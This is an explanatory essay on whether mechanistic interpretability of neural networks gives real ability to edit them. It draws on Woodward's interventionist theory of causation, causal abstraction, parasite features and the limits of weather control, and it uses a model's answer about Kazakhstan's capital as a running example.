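# Whether understanding a neural network mechanism confers the ability to change it

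## Explanations, mechanisms and changes in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Programmers specify the form of the arithmetic, but an automatic training procedure sets the numbers used in it, and a large language model has billions of them. Nobody knows in advance how such a model will arrive at a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out afterwards. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Much of the field's appeal comes from the hope that someone who understands how a network produces a behaviour can also change it, for instance by correcting an error or removing dangerous knowledge.

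It is unclear whether understanding a mechanism in a neural network gives someone the ability to change it. A network looks like the ideal case. A brain allows only partial recording and crude interference, whereas an artificial network's internal states are open to both observation and intervention, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Anyone with a model's files can read and overwrite every number in them, but they still have to know which numbers to overwrite, what to replace them with, and what else will change as a result. Barez and colleagues note that many studies assume understanding leads directly to safer systems, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

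Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A language model whose training text stops in 2021 may well complete "The capital of Kazakhstan is" with "Nur-Sultan". An engineer might want the model to answer "Astana" instead.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer then revises the vector at every token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

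Each layer contains two kinds of component. The first kind, attention heads, moves information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A final matrix converts the mixture into a vector that the head adds to the stream. In the Kazakhstan sentence, a head could carry information about the country from the position of its name to the position of "is", where the model has to produce the next token.

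Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each position separately. A block multiplies the stream vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts.

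Both sorts of component add to the stream and erase nothing outright. If h is the stream before a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, the stream after the layer is

h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

The final stream therefore equals the starting vectors plus what every head and block added. The model multiplies the final vector by one last matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then chooses a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

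Because the final stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one head or block contributed to the score for "Astana". But each term depends on the stream that earlier components have produced, so deleting one term also changes later terms, and the resulting score can differ considerably from the original score minus the deleted term's contribution.

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they are the same for every input. Activations, such as the stream vectors and neuron values, are the numbers that the model computes from the weights for each input. Changing an activation affects a single run of the model, while a change to a weight persists and can affect every input whose computation uses that weight.

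### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights. It runs the model on a stretch of text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. Training then uses calculus to find, for every weight at once, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly that way. Repeating these steps over an enormous body of text produces a model that can name capitals, although no programmer entered them. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

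Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An engineer could write some questions about Kazakhstan with "Astana" as the answer and train the model on those. The gradient determines which numbers to change and by how much, so the engineer doesn't need to know where the model stores the name of a capital. This general method of changing networks existed before anyone could explain them, and any claim about the value of explanations has to take it into account.

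### Tools for reading and changing a network

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene on it. The standard tool for observation is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. They might collect stream vectors from many prompts, label each by the continent of the country in the prompt, and test the classifier on new prompts. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers placed in the hidden layers. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it, since activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

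Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty, which is that single neurons make poor units of analysis. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where a feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Its training minimises

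‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

in which h is the original activation, D the dictionary and z the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features, so that most of them stay at zero; λ sets the balance. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Central Asian countries". The label is a guess about what the feature does, and it needs a test.

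Tests of that sort require an intervention, a change made to one variable from outside. In ablation, researchers replace a component's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. In activation patching, they replace it with the activation from a different run. For example, they could run the model on "The capital of Uzbekistan is", record the output of one MLP block, and insert it while the model processes the sentence about Kazakhstan. If the answer shifts towards "Tashkent", the block's output carries information about the country that the rest of the model uses. Researchers measure the effect as the change in a score, such as the gap between the logits of two answers, when they make the replacement.

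Steering and weight editing target the behaviour itself. Steering changes activations while the model runs, usually by replacing an activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength. A common choice of v is the average activation over examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average over examples of the unwanted behaviour. Editing changes the weights directly to alter a specific behaviour or stored fact. One widely used form adds the product of a column vector u and a row vector k to a single weight matrix. For an input x, this adds (k·x)u to the matrix's output, so the edit has a strong effect on inputs that point along k and none on inputs at right angles to it. The engineer would choose k to match the activation that "Kazakhstan" produces, and u to raise the score of "Astana". But few real activations are at an exact right angle to k, so even a narrow edit affects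 other inputs to some degree.

### Where, what and how

People claim to understand a mechanism on the basis of different kinds of findings, and the differences matter when they try to change something. Often the finding comes from localization, which means identifying the components of a network that carry or produce a behaviour. For example, researchers might find that a network's output of a capital's name depends on the MLP blocks of certain middle layers, at the position of the country's name. Barez and colleagues call localization a useful starting point but warn against treating it as more than that. Networks often process the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. The place where a fact is stored is also not always the best place to edit it.

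A claim about what a component represents, such as that a certain direction stands for Kazakhstan, goes further because it is about content. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "representation" for activation patterns that meet criteria of information, use and misrepresentation. Roughly, the pattern must carry information about the thing, the rest of the network must use the pattern, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong, for example by occurring when the text is about Kyrgyzstan. A probe can provide evidence for the information criterion at most.

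A mechanism, properly speaking, consists of the parts of a network and the causal relations among them that together produce a given behaviour. This usage comes from the philosophy of science. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka adopt a definition by the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, on which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Interpretability researchers usually represent a mechanism as a circuit, a selection of the network's components and the connections between them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) require a complete explanation to include an algorithm and a mapping that locates each of its steps in the network. Their example is a network that recognises rectangles, in which some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final component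 performs a logical AND to confirm that there are four right angles.

Someone who knew all that about the rectangle network could predict what would happen if the final component were changed to require three right angles. Someone who knew only that the final component mattered could break the recogniser but would have to guess how to alter it. In principle, then, knowing how the parts work together should be most useful to a person who wants to make a change, because only that knowledge lets them predict what the rest of the network will do with the new value. However, there may be no single correct account of how the parts work together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition, on the grounds that mechanisms span several levels and no level is uniquely correct. If so, a description in terms of attention heads and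 another in terms of features could both be accurate and still suggest different places to intervene.

### Five standards for being able to change a network

"Able to change it" is as vague a phrase as "understand it". It can mean at least five things, each more demanding than the last.

1. The intervention has some effect. Ablating a block makes "Nur-Sultan" less likely, and it does not matter what the model produces instead. Plain damage meets this standard.
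2. The intervention has the intended effect. The model now completes the sentence with "Astana".
3. It has the intended effect without side effects. Uzbekistan keeps its capital, the model can still identify Nursultan Nazarbayev, the former president whose name the city bore, and it still answers "Nur-Sultan" to a question about the capital's name in 2020.
4. The effect lasts and holds on new inputs. "Astana" comes out under rewordings, in other languages and in answer to a question about where the Kazakh parliament sits, and it survives later rounds of training.
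5. The effect is better than anyone could have had without the explanation.

An explanation that has passed a causal test meets the lowest standard almost automatically, because the test involved changing a component and observing a change in the output. This is one reason the link between understanding and control can seem closer than it is. The harder standards require separate measurements. For side effects, Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which divides the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. The score reflects only the side effects that the controls cover, so if an edit garbles questions about 2020, the damage won't lower the score unless the controls include such a question.

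The fifth standard requires comparison with a baseline, a method that needs no explanation of the mechanism. In the Kazakhstan example, the obvious baselines are fine-tuning the model and stating in the prompt that the capital is called Astana again. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. Their checklist includes targeted effects that leave other abilities intact, generalisation across settings, and better results than prompting and fine-tuning. They equate a finding's practical value with the leverage it adds over simpler methods. Leverage here means the wanted change that a feasible intervention produces, minus the unwanted change.

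Only the fifth standard shows that understanding *conferred* the ability, because conferring an ability means giving someone an ability they lacked. Suppose an edit based on a detailed circuit analysis meets the first four standards, but an afternoon of fine-tuning would have met them equally well. The engineer understands the network and can change it, but the ability did not come from the understanding. Orgad and colleagues apply the same condition when they define an action as a decision that people make in response to a finding and would not have made otherwise.

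A fair comparison has to separate understanding a network from having access to its internals. Steering requires access because it adds a vector to the network's activations. But one can compute the vector by subtracting one average activation from another, and find the best layer by trying each in turn, without knowing how the model computes anything. Success with this method is therefore due to access and search. To credit an explanation, one has to show that it led to a better place, vector or change than search would have found, or to an equally good one with less work. An explanation that leads to a less effective change than fine-tuning may still be true, and it may be useful for predicting failures or auditing a model.

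Philosophers and scientists disagree about how often an explanation will meet this last standard. Some hold that causal knowledge is knowledge of where to intervene, so a correct account of a mechanism already shows how to change it. Others point to weather, genomes and ecosystems, where scientists have good causal models but little ability to change the systems they describe. Still others hold that people can change networks well without explaining them. Fine-tuning is the clearest example, and another is prompting, which *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats as a way of intervening on a model in its own right.

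## The view that knowing causes shows where to intervene

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, the philosopher James Woodward (2000) defends in detail the idea that explaining something means knowing what would change it. He argues against Carl Hempel's older account, which holds that scientists explain an event when they deduce it from a law of nature and facts about the situation. Woodward repeats a well-known counterexample. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr Jones regularly takes them, so Mr Jones does not get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills don't explain why he doesn't get pregnant, since he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

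Woodward holds that an explanation must help answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For example, a gas in a sealed, rigid container obeys the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. If someone heats the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin, its pressure rises by a tenth. The same law gives the pressure the gas would have had at 360 kelvin, or in a container twice as large. Anyone who can answer such questions knows which quantities to change to get a different pressure, which is why explanation and control seem to belong together.

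### What counts as an intervention

Falling air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so a low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming, but changing the reading would not change the weather. Woodward distinguishes two interpretations of the sentence "if the barometer were falling, there would be a storm". The sentence is true if it means that one can infer a storm from a falling barometer, but false if it means that someone could cause a storm by lowering the reading. For Woodward, only the second interpretation matters for explanation.

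An experiment could establish this, but only if the experimenter changed the reading in the right way. Woodward imagines someone who lets a random number generator choose a high or a low reading, moves the dial there and drives a nail through it. The storms come and go as before. An experimenter who instead lowered the reading by lowering the air pressure of the whole region would get a storm, and might wrongly credit the barometer. Woodward excludes such cases with four conditions. A process I is an intervention on a variable X, for the purpose of testing whether X affects Y, if:

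1. I changes X, and the change in X is due entirely to I;
2. the hypothesis under test implies that this change in X will change Y;
3. I affects Y, if at all, only through X;
4. I does not correlate with other causes of Y, apart from those on the route from I through X to Y.

A drug trial breaks the third condition if patients recover because they know they are getting treatment. It breaks the fourth if the healthier patients end up in the treatment group. None of the conditions mentions human beings, so a natural process can count as an intervention too.

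In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward restates the contrast in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which do(B = low) means that someone sets the barometer reading to low and B = low means that someone observes a low reading. Suppose the air pressure falls on three days in ten, and storms come on exactly those days. Then P(storm | B = low) is 1, while P(storm | do(B = low)) is 0.3, the same as if nobody had touched the barometer.

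### Invariance and modularity

A relationship is invariant, in Woodward's sense, if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the variables in it. The link between barometer readings and storms breaks when someone nails the needle in place, so it explains nothing. Relationships that survive some interventions can be more or less invariant. Woodward borrows an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, in which someone drives on a flat, dry road and measures how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. Haavelmo conceded that this relationship might be all a driver needs. But it fails on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic adjusts the engine, whereas the physical principles behind the engine hold in all those conditions. Woodward thinks the pedal rule explains the car's speed, but only shallowly, and that those principles explain it better because they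 can be used to answer more what-if questions.

Knowing thermodynamics gives a driver on a flat road no extra control, but knowing how the engine works helps someone who has to repair the car or predict its speed in the mountains. If this carries over to other systems, knowing a mechanism should help most when conditions change or a simple rule stops working.

Someone who repairs one part of a car also assumes that the other parts will go on working as before. A system is modular if one of its causal relations can change while the others stay the same. Pearl builds modularity into his method. He represents a system as a set of equations, one for each variable, with that variable's direct causes on the right-hand side. To represent an intervention on a variable, he replaces its equation with the new value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

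This procedure can distinguish between models that fit the same observations. Suppose that in one model Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V, where U and V are unmeasured influences. In a rival model, Y = 2X + U and Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. Both imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z. But if someone raises Y by one unit without changing X, Z rises by three in the first model and does not change in the rival. A person could therefore have a model that fits every observation and still intervene in the wrong place.

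### Control in principle and control in practice

Woodward writes that explanatory relationships allow control "in principle". The qualification matters because an explanation must describe correctly what would happen if someone changed the cause, but nobody has to be able to change it. The Moon's gravity explains the tides, for example, even though nobody can move the Moon. Physicists can still calculate from Newtonian theory that if the Moon were twice as far away, its tide-raising force would be about an eighth as strong.

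In his encyclopedia entry, Woodward considers the possibility that no physical process could move the Moon without also affecting the tides by some other route, because a body massive enough to pull the Moon out of place would also pull on the oceans. In that case, a proper intervention on the Moon would be physically impossible. Woodward still counts the causal claim as true, because we can use well-established theory to work out reliably what such an intervention would do.

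His account therefore does not imply that a person who can explain something can change it. The cases of weather, genomes and ecosystems do not refute it, and neither does the Moon. Control in practice requires at least five things beyond a correct causal explanation.

Using a cause to change its effect requires access to the cause. The Moon causes tides, for example, but people cannot move it. The cause must also have a large enough effect, and it may have little overall effect if it works along two routes that cancel out. Cartwright (2002), in *From Causation to Explanation and Back*, discusses birth control pills, which can cause thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. Depending on the strength of the two effects, thrombosis might be equally common with and without the pills.

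Control also requires specificity, meaning that a cause adjusts the outcome finely and affects little else. A radio's tuning dial gives finer control than its power switch because it selects among stations instead of only turning the sound on or off. A power cut is less specific still, because it also turns off the refrigerator. Ablating a component of a neural network can similarly disrupt other behaviors along with the one being targeted.

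The relationship has to hold under the conditions where someone wants to use it. Woodward cites Eric Veblen's research on New Hampshire elections between 1960 and 1972. The vote for the *Manchester Union Leader*'s candidate rose 22 percent when the paper's coverage of that candidate went from below average to above average. Woodward accepts that the coverage caused the votes. But he doubts that the effect would have lasted if the very conservative paper had started endorsing liberals, or that the *Los Angeles Times* could have had the same influence on conservative voters in Orange County.

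Finally, one needs a target outcome described precisely enough to show whether a change has achieved it. Making the model "more accurate about Kazakhstan" is too vague a goal to guide an edit, and a much better one is making it answer "Astana" rather than "Nur-Sultan" when asked about the country's present capital.

### How biologists choose among causes

Most scientific explanations offer more control than the explanation of the tides, partly because scientists choose causes with control in mind. In *Causal Explanation in Biology*, the philosopher Lauren Ross (2026) starts from Woodward's account and asks how biologists choose a few explanatory causes from the enormous number that any outcome has. Ross argues that they first need a well-defined target, meaning a particular property and a contrast. If a patient hears a pulsing sound in the right ear, a doctor might ask why it is in the right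 ear rather than the left, why it pulses rather than staying steady, or why the patient hears ringing at all. Each question may have a different answer.

Ross then sets three standards. The lowest, minimal control, requires that some change to the cause would change the target in the circumstances of interest. The measles virus meets this standard for measles, but the Big Bang does not, even though there would be no measles without it. This is because the question is why a living patient has the disease rather than not.

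Biologists also look for what Ross calls ideal control, which is fast, strong and stable. Physiologists cite enzymes when explaining some reactions in the body because, without them, those reactions would take years or decades instead of seconds or hours. A diet without vitamin C is a strong cause of scurvy because it almost always produces the disease, and a stable one because it does so regardless of the person's climate, exercise or genes. An unhealthy diet is a weaker cause of cardiovascular disease, so biologists also include genetics and exercise in the explanation.

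Her third standard is more control. An explanation improves when it includes the steps between the initial cause and the outcome, because each step is another place to intervene. Measles vaccines, for example, act on immune cells, which come later in the process than exposure to the virus.

The measles case is a good argument for studying mechanisms, because knowing the steps by which the virus causes the disease reveals several places to intervene instead of one. Ross specifies, however, that her standards concern *information* about control, and she also mentions the Moon as a cause that people cannot manipulate. Her account also implies that selection produces part of the apparent link between explanation and control. If biologists prefer to cite causes that are useful for control, their explanations will tend to name such causes, but this gives no reason to expect that every outcome has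 one.

### Cartwright's objections

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that no single kind of manipulation can test every causal claim. Many systems, such as a carburettor or the human circulatory system, are designed so that people often cannot change one cause without changing others or interfering with the process by which it produces its effect. People also test some causal claims without varying the cause. To find out whether a drought has left a forest ready to burn, one would keep the dryness as it is and vary the possible triggers. Cartwright concludes that there are many kinds of causal relation, and that one has to know what kind of system one is dealing with before devising a test.

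In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Woodward replies to two broader charges that Cartwright made in other papers. She compared his account to operationalism, the doctrine that a claim makes sense only if people can carry out one particular test. Woodward answers that he requires there to be a fact about what an intervention would do, whether or not anyone can perform it, and that purely observational data can provide evidence about such facts.

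She also objected that Woodward lets usefulness for manipulation override every other mark of causation, such as a continuous physical process between cause and effect. He accepts that his account uses a single criterion, but asks for a clear case in which another criterion gives a better answer. When a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, no energy passes from the gardener to the plant. But watering would have saved it, so on Woodward's criterion the failure to water was a cause of its death.

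The dry forest example is less of a problem for Woodward than it may seem, because he allows combinations of interventions, in which someone holds one variable fixed while changing another. The carburettor example is a harder problem. Woodward can say that each locked cause is still a cause, because there is a fact about what would happen if it changed alone. But a mechanic who cannot change it alone gets little use from that fact. How much control an explanation gives therefore depends on how far someone can change the system's parts separately.

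### Why a neural network looks like the best case

It is hard to think of a system that permits separate changes more readily than an artificial neural network. Its program already has the form that Pearl uses for causal models. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. This is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes. For a given input and a given intervention, chance plays no part in the result. To set a neuron to zero, a researcher replaces one part of the equation for H₂ and leaves f₁ and f₃ as they were. At the level of these equations, then, the network is modular by construction.

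Overwriting an activation satisfies Woodward's conditions for an intervention almost automatically. The researcher's command alone determines the new value, and the command can affect the output only through the later computations that use that value. The network has no equivalent of the placebo effect, in which a patient gets better because he expects to.

Networks also largely meet the practical conditions. Anyone who has the weights has access to every variable, although Orgad and colleagues point out that this excludes outsiders who want to study a company's proprietary model. Woodward observes that nobody can both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient, which is why medical trials compare groups. A network can be copied exactly, so a researcher can run it on the same input with and without a change, and the difference between the outputs is the effect of the change.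 The researcher can repeat the comparison on thousands of other prompts to check for side effects and stability, and can discard the altered copy if it turns out badly. The target can be a number, such as the logit of "Astana" minus the logit of "Nur-Sultan".

Because the equations are known, researchers can estimate the effect of a change before making it. If s is the score of interest and h is an activation, a small change Δh alters the score by about (∂s/∂h)Δh. With a derivative of 0.5, raising the activation by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.05. A single backward calculation through the network gives this derivative for every activation and weight, billions in all. Biologists and economists have no comparable method. The estimate becomes unreliable for larger changes, but researchers can make the change and measure the result.

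In one sense, a trained network's program already contains a complete set of answers to what-if questions about the network. But hardly anyone would call a file of billions of weights an explanation. Woodward holds that explanatory information has to be accessible to the people who use it, and nobody can take in a list that long. Fine-tuning already uses gradients to change networks without any explanation. For understanding to add anything, researchers need a description that is short enough to grasp and still lets them predict the effects of interventions correctly.

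### Testing a short description of a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm with a few variables correctly describes a network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on its variables has the same results as the corresponding interventions inside the network. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which combine activation patching in the network with a matching swap in the algorithm.

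In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a small network that receives four items and must report whether x₁ = x₂ has the same truth value as x₃ = x₄. One hypothesis is that the network checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is AABB, in which both pairs are equal, and the source input is CDEF, in which neither pair is. The right answer to each is "true". If the algorithm runs on the base input but its variable for the left pair is given the value from the source, the left pair counts as unequal and the right pair as equal, so the algorithm returns "false".

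The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network by taking the activations that supposedly carry the left-hand result in the source run and copying them into the base run. If the network also answers "false", which it did for neither input on its own, the hypothesis has passed a demanding test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

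The accuracy depends on which tests the researcher runs. Asiaee notes that swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5, so the two support different claims. By a standard statistical bound that Asiaee uses, about 740 tests are enough to estimate the accuracy to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence, provided the researcher fixes the number in advance. Researchers who instead stop when the results look good need a stricter method.

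This assumes that the researcher knows which activations to copy. Often a variable corresponds to a direction involving many neurons rather than to particular neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the run continue. In distributed alignment search, a widely used method, the map is essentially a rotation. Training adjusts it so that the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

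### When almost any algorithm fits

Training the map may produce one that makes a false hypothesis look true. Sutter and colleagues proved that the test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The two most important assumptions are that the activations in each layer still identify the input uniquely and that every possible output is reachable from some state of each layer. A complicated enough map can then encode, for every combination of inputs, a state from which the network will produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The other assumptions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the algorithm's steps can be put in the same order as the network's layers, and that the network solves the task.

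Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. With linear maps, accuracy on the equality task dropped substantially at the network's third layer, as if the variables had become harder to find there, but with nonlinear maps it did not. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Even in untrained models with random weights, nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for this task with 100 percent accuracy. Linear maps came close to that only with a fully trained model.

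The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Still, they measured accuracy on examples they kept out of training, so a good result on new examples does not by itself remove the worry.

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that these can mislead too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction, since it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers have found clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks.

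One thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and adds a neuron that registers the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose the neuron's value is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and a separate direction in the model runs from −1 for singular to +1 for plural. A sentence about a woman is then at (2, −1) and a sentence about a man at (−2, −1). A linear map can define a new coordinate along the diagonal between the two axes. Replacing the diagonal coordinate of the man's sentence with that of the woman's adds 2 to both values and moves the man's sentence to (0, 1). The model then continues with "are" instead of "is", as though it chose the verb according to gender.

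Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature and found such features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. The swap does not meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention on gender, because it also changes the number direction and so affects the verb by another route. Similarly, moving a barometer's needle with a machine that also makes storms would not count as an intervention on the needle.

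Yet the swap does control the verb, so someone could use it to turn singular verbs into plural ones while believing something false about how the model chooses them. Successfully changing a behaviour is therefore only weak evidence for the explanation that suggested the change. The evidence is stronger if the explanation also correctly predicts the effects of other interventions, especially those not used to find it.

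A correct abstraction may also leave open where to intervene. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without this showing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Locating them requires constructive abstraction, a stricter relation that assigns each variable in the algorithm its own separate block of variables in the network.

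### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Woodward asks whether an explanation correctly describes what an intervention would do, whereas Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can do something useful with the explanation. In their position paper, they call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, such as making the model safer or more accurate. Actionability varies along two dimensions: concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation, which is how well they have tested its usefulness. A claim that findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both, while a method for editing facts in a model's weights, with measurements of its results, scores high.

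Orgad and colleagues' criteria include a version of Woodward's requirement, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. For example, researchers who claim to have found the component that makes comparisons when a model sorts a list should be able to intervene on it to swap two chosen items. Orgad and colleagues think much of the field falls short of their standard. They report that 21.8 percent of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

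Some researchers defend interpretability as basic science. David Bau, for example, argues that research should follow curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues answer that they are not asking every project to produce an immediate application, only asking the field to keep track of what its findings make possible. One of their examples supports Bau's case. A 2021 analysis of MLP blocks as a kind of memory recommended no action, but it pointed later researchers towards methods for editing facts. It would have been judged poorly in 2021 under a strict requirement that research be actionable.

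Other critics think safety is the only goal that matters, and worry that interpretability could also help developers build more powerful models. Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard that covers both safety and performance.

The more serious doubt is whether interpretability can meet the standard at all. Practitioners will want decisive evidence that its methods outperform the alternatives with little extra effort, and Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research have no such evidence. They reply that the field is young, that modern models have existed in their current form for only about five years, and that comparisons with ordinary methods would reduce the scepticism. The field's youth is a reason for patience, but it does not make success more likely. Orgad and colleagues also describe surgical interventions, which involve finding the components behind an unwanted behaviour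 and repairing only those, as "not yet fully practical".

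## Weather: good forecasts and almost no control

The equations that govern the atmosphere are well known. They apply the laws of motion and heat to moist air, and weather services solve them by computer every day to produce forecasts that keep improving. This causal knowledge has not enabled people to weaken or divert storms. Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues report in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) that no study has succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world. Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues still describe weather control as far from operational practice in *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control* (2026).

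In September 1961, a crew tried to weaken Hurricane Esther by seeding its eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the eye, with silver iodide from a plane. A second aircraft then measured less kinetic energy there. But hurricanes also weaken without seeding, and Project STORMFURY, which ran from 1962 to 1981, never established that seeding had a robust effect, as Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) recount in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*.

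This is consistent with Woodward, who claims only that explanations allow control in principle. The reason we have so little control over the weather matters for neural networks, because a network may or may not present the same obstacle.

### Why small differences grow

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of convection, the process in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. It has three variables. The intensity of the motion is x, while y and z are horizontal and vertical temperature differences:

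dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The usual settings are σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. On a graph, the system's path looks like a butterfly's two wings, one where x is positive and one where x is negative. The system circles in one wing and crosses to the other at irregular intervals.

Nothing in these equations is random, so the exact starting state determines the whole future. But two states that start a small distance δ₀ apart separate exponentially on average, so that after time t their distance is roughly

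δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is about 0.9 for this model. The distance therefore grows tenfold about every 2.5 units of time, in which the system completes three or four circuits of a wing. A forecaster who measures the starting state ten times more accurately gains only those 2.5 units of extra forecast.

The same formula also gives a reason for optimism about control. A push of 0.001 can produce a difference of 1 in fewer than eight units of time. The sensitivity that limits forecasting could also let a small push have a large effect, provided someone can work out which push leads to which future.

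### Steering a simulated hurricane

The meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed in 2002 that people might control the world's weather through a series of small, precisely calculated changes to the atmosphere. He expected the necessary changes to shrink as observations and forecasts improved.

He and his colleagues calculated them by adapting a standard forecasting method called four-dimensional variational analysis. Forecasters use it to find the smallest adjustment to their estimate of the present weather that makes the model fit the observations over the next few hours. Hoffman's group replaced those later observations with an outcome they wanted. The method runs a linearised version of the model backwards to calculate how sensitive the result is to every starting value. Neural network training uses the same mathematics to calculate gradients.

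In *Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner applied this to a simulation of Hurricane Iniki, which struck Hawaii in 1992. They calculated changes to put the storm about 100 kilometres further west after six hours, and the simulated storm moved there. According to Time, the wind changes were no more than five miles an hour.

In other experiments they minimised damage instead. The quantity to minimise was

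J = J₀ + λΣJ_d,

where J₀ measures the size of the initial change, J_d is the estimated damage at each time checked, and λ here is a weight that sets the balance between them. The damage at each place was the value of its property multiplied by a fraction that rose from zero at a wind speed of 25 metres per second to one at 90. In *Using 4D-Var to Minimize Property Damage in an MM5-Simulated Hurricane*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner tried this on Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. They allowed changes to temperature only, and the largest came to about 5 kelvin in isolated spots near the storm's centre. Damaging winds over Miami shrank between the fourth and sixth hours and then returned. The formula had counted damage only in those two hours.

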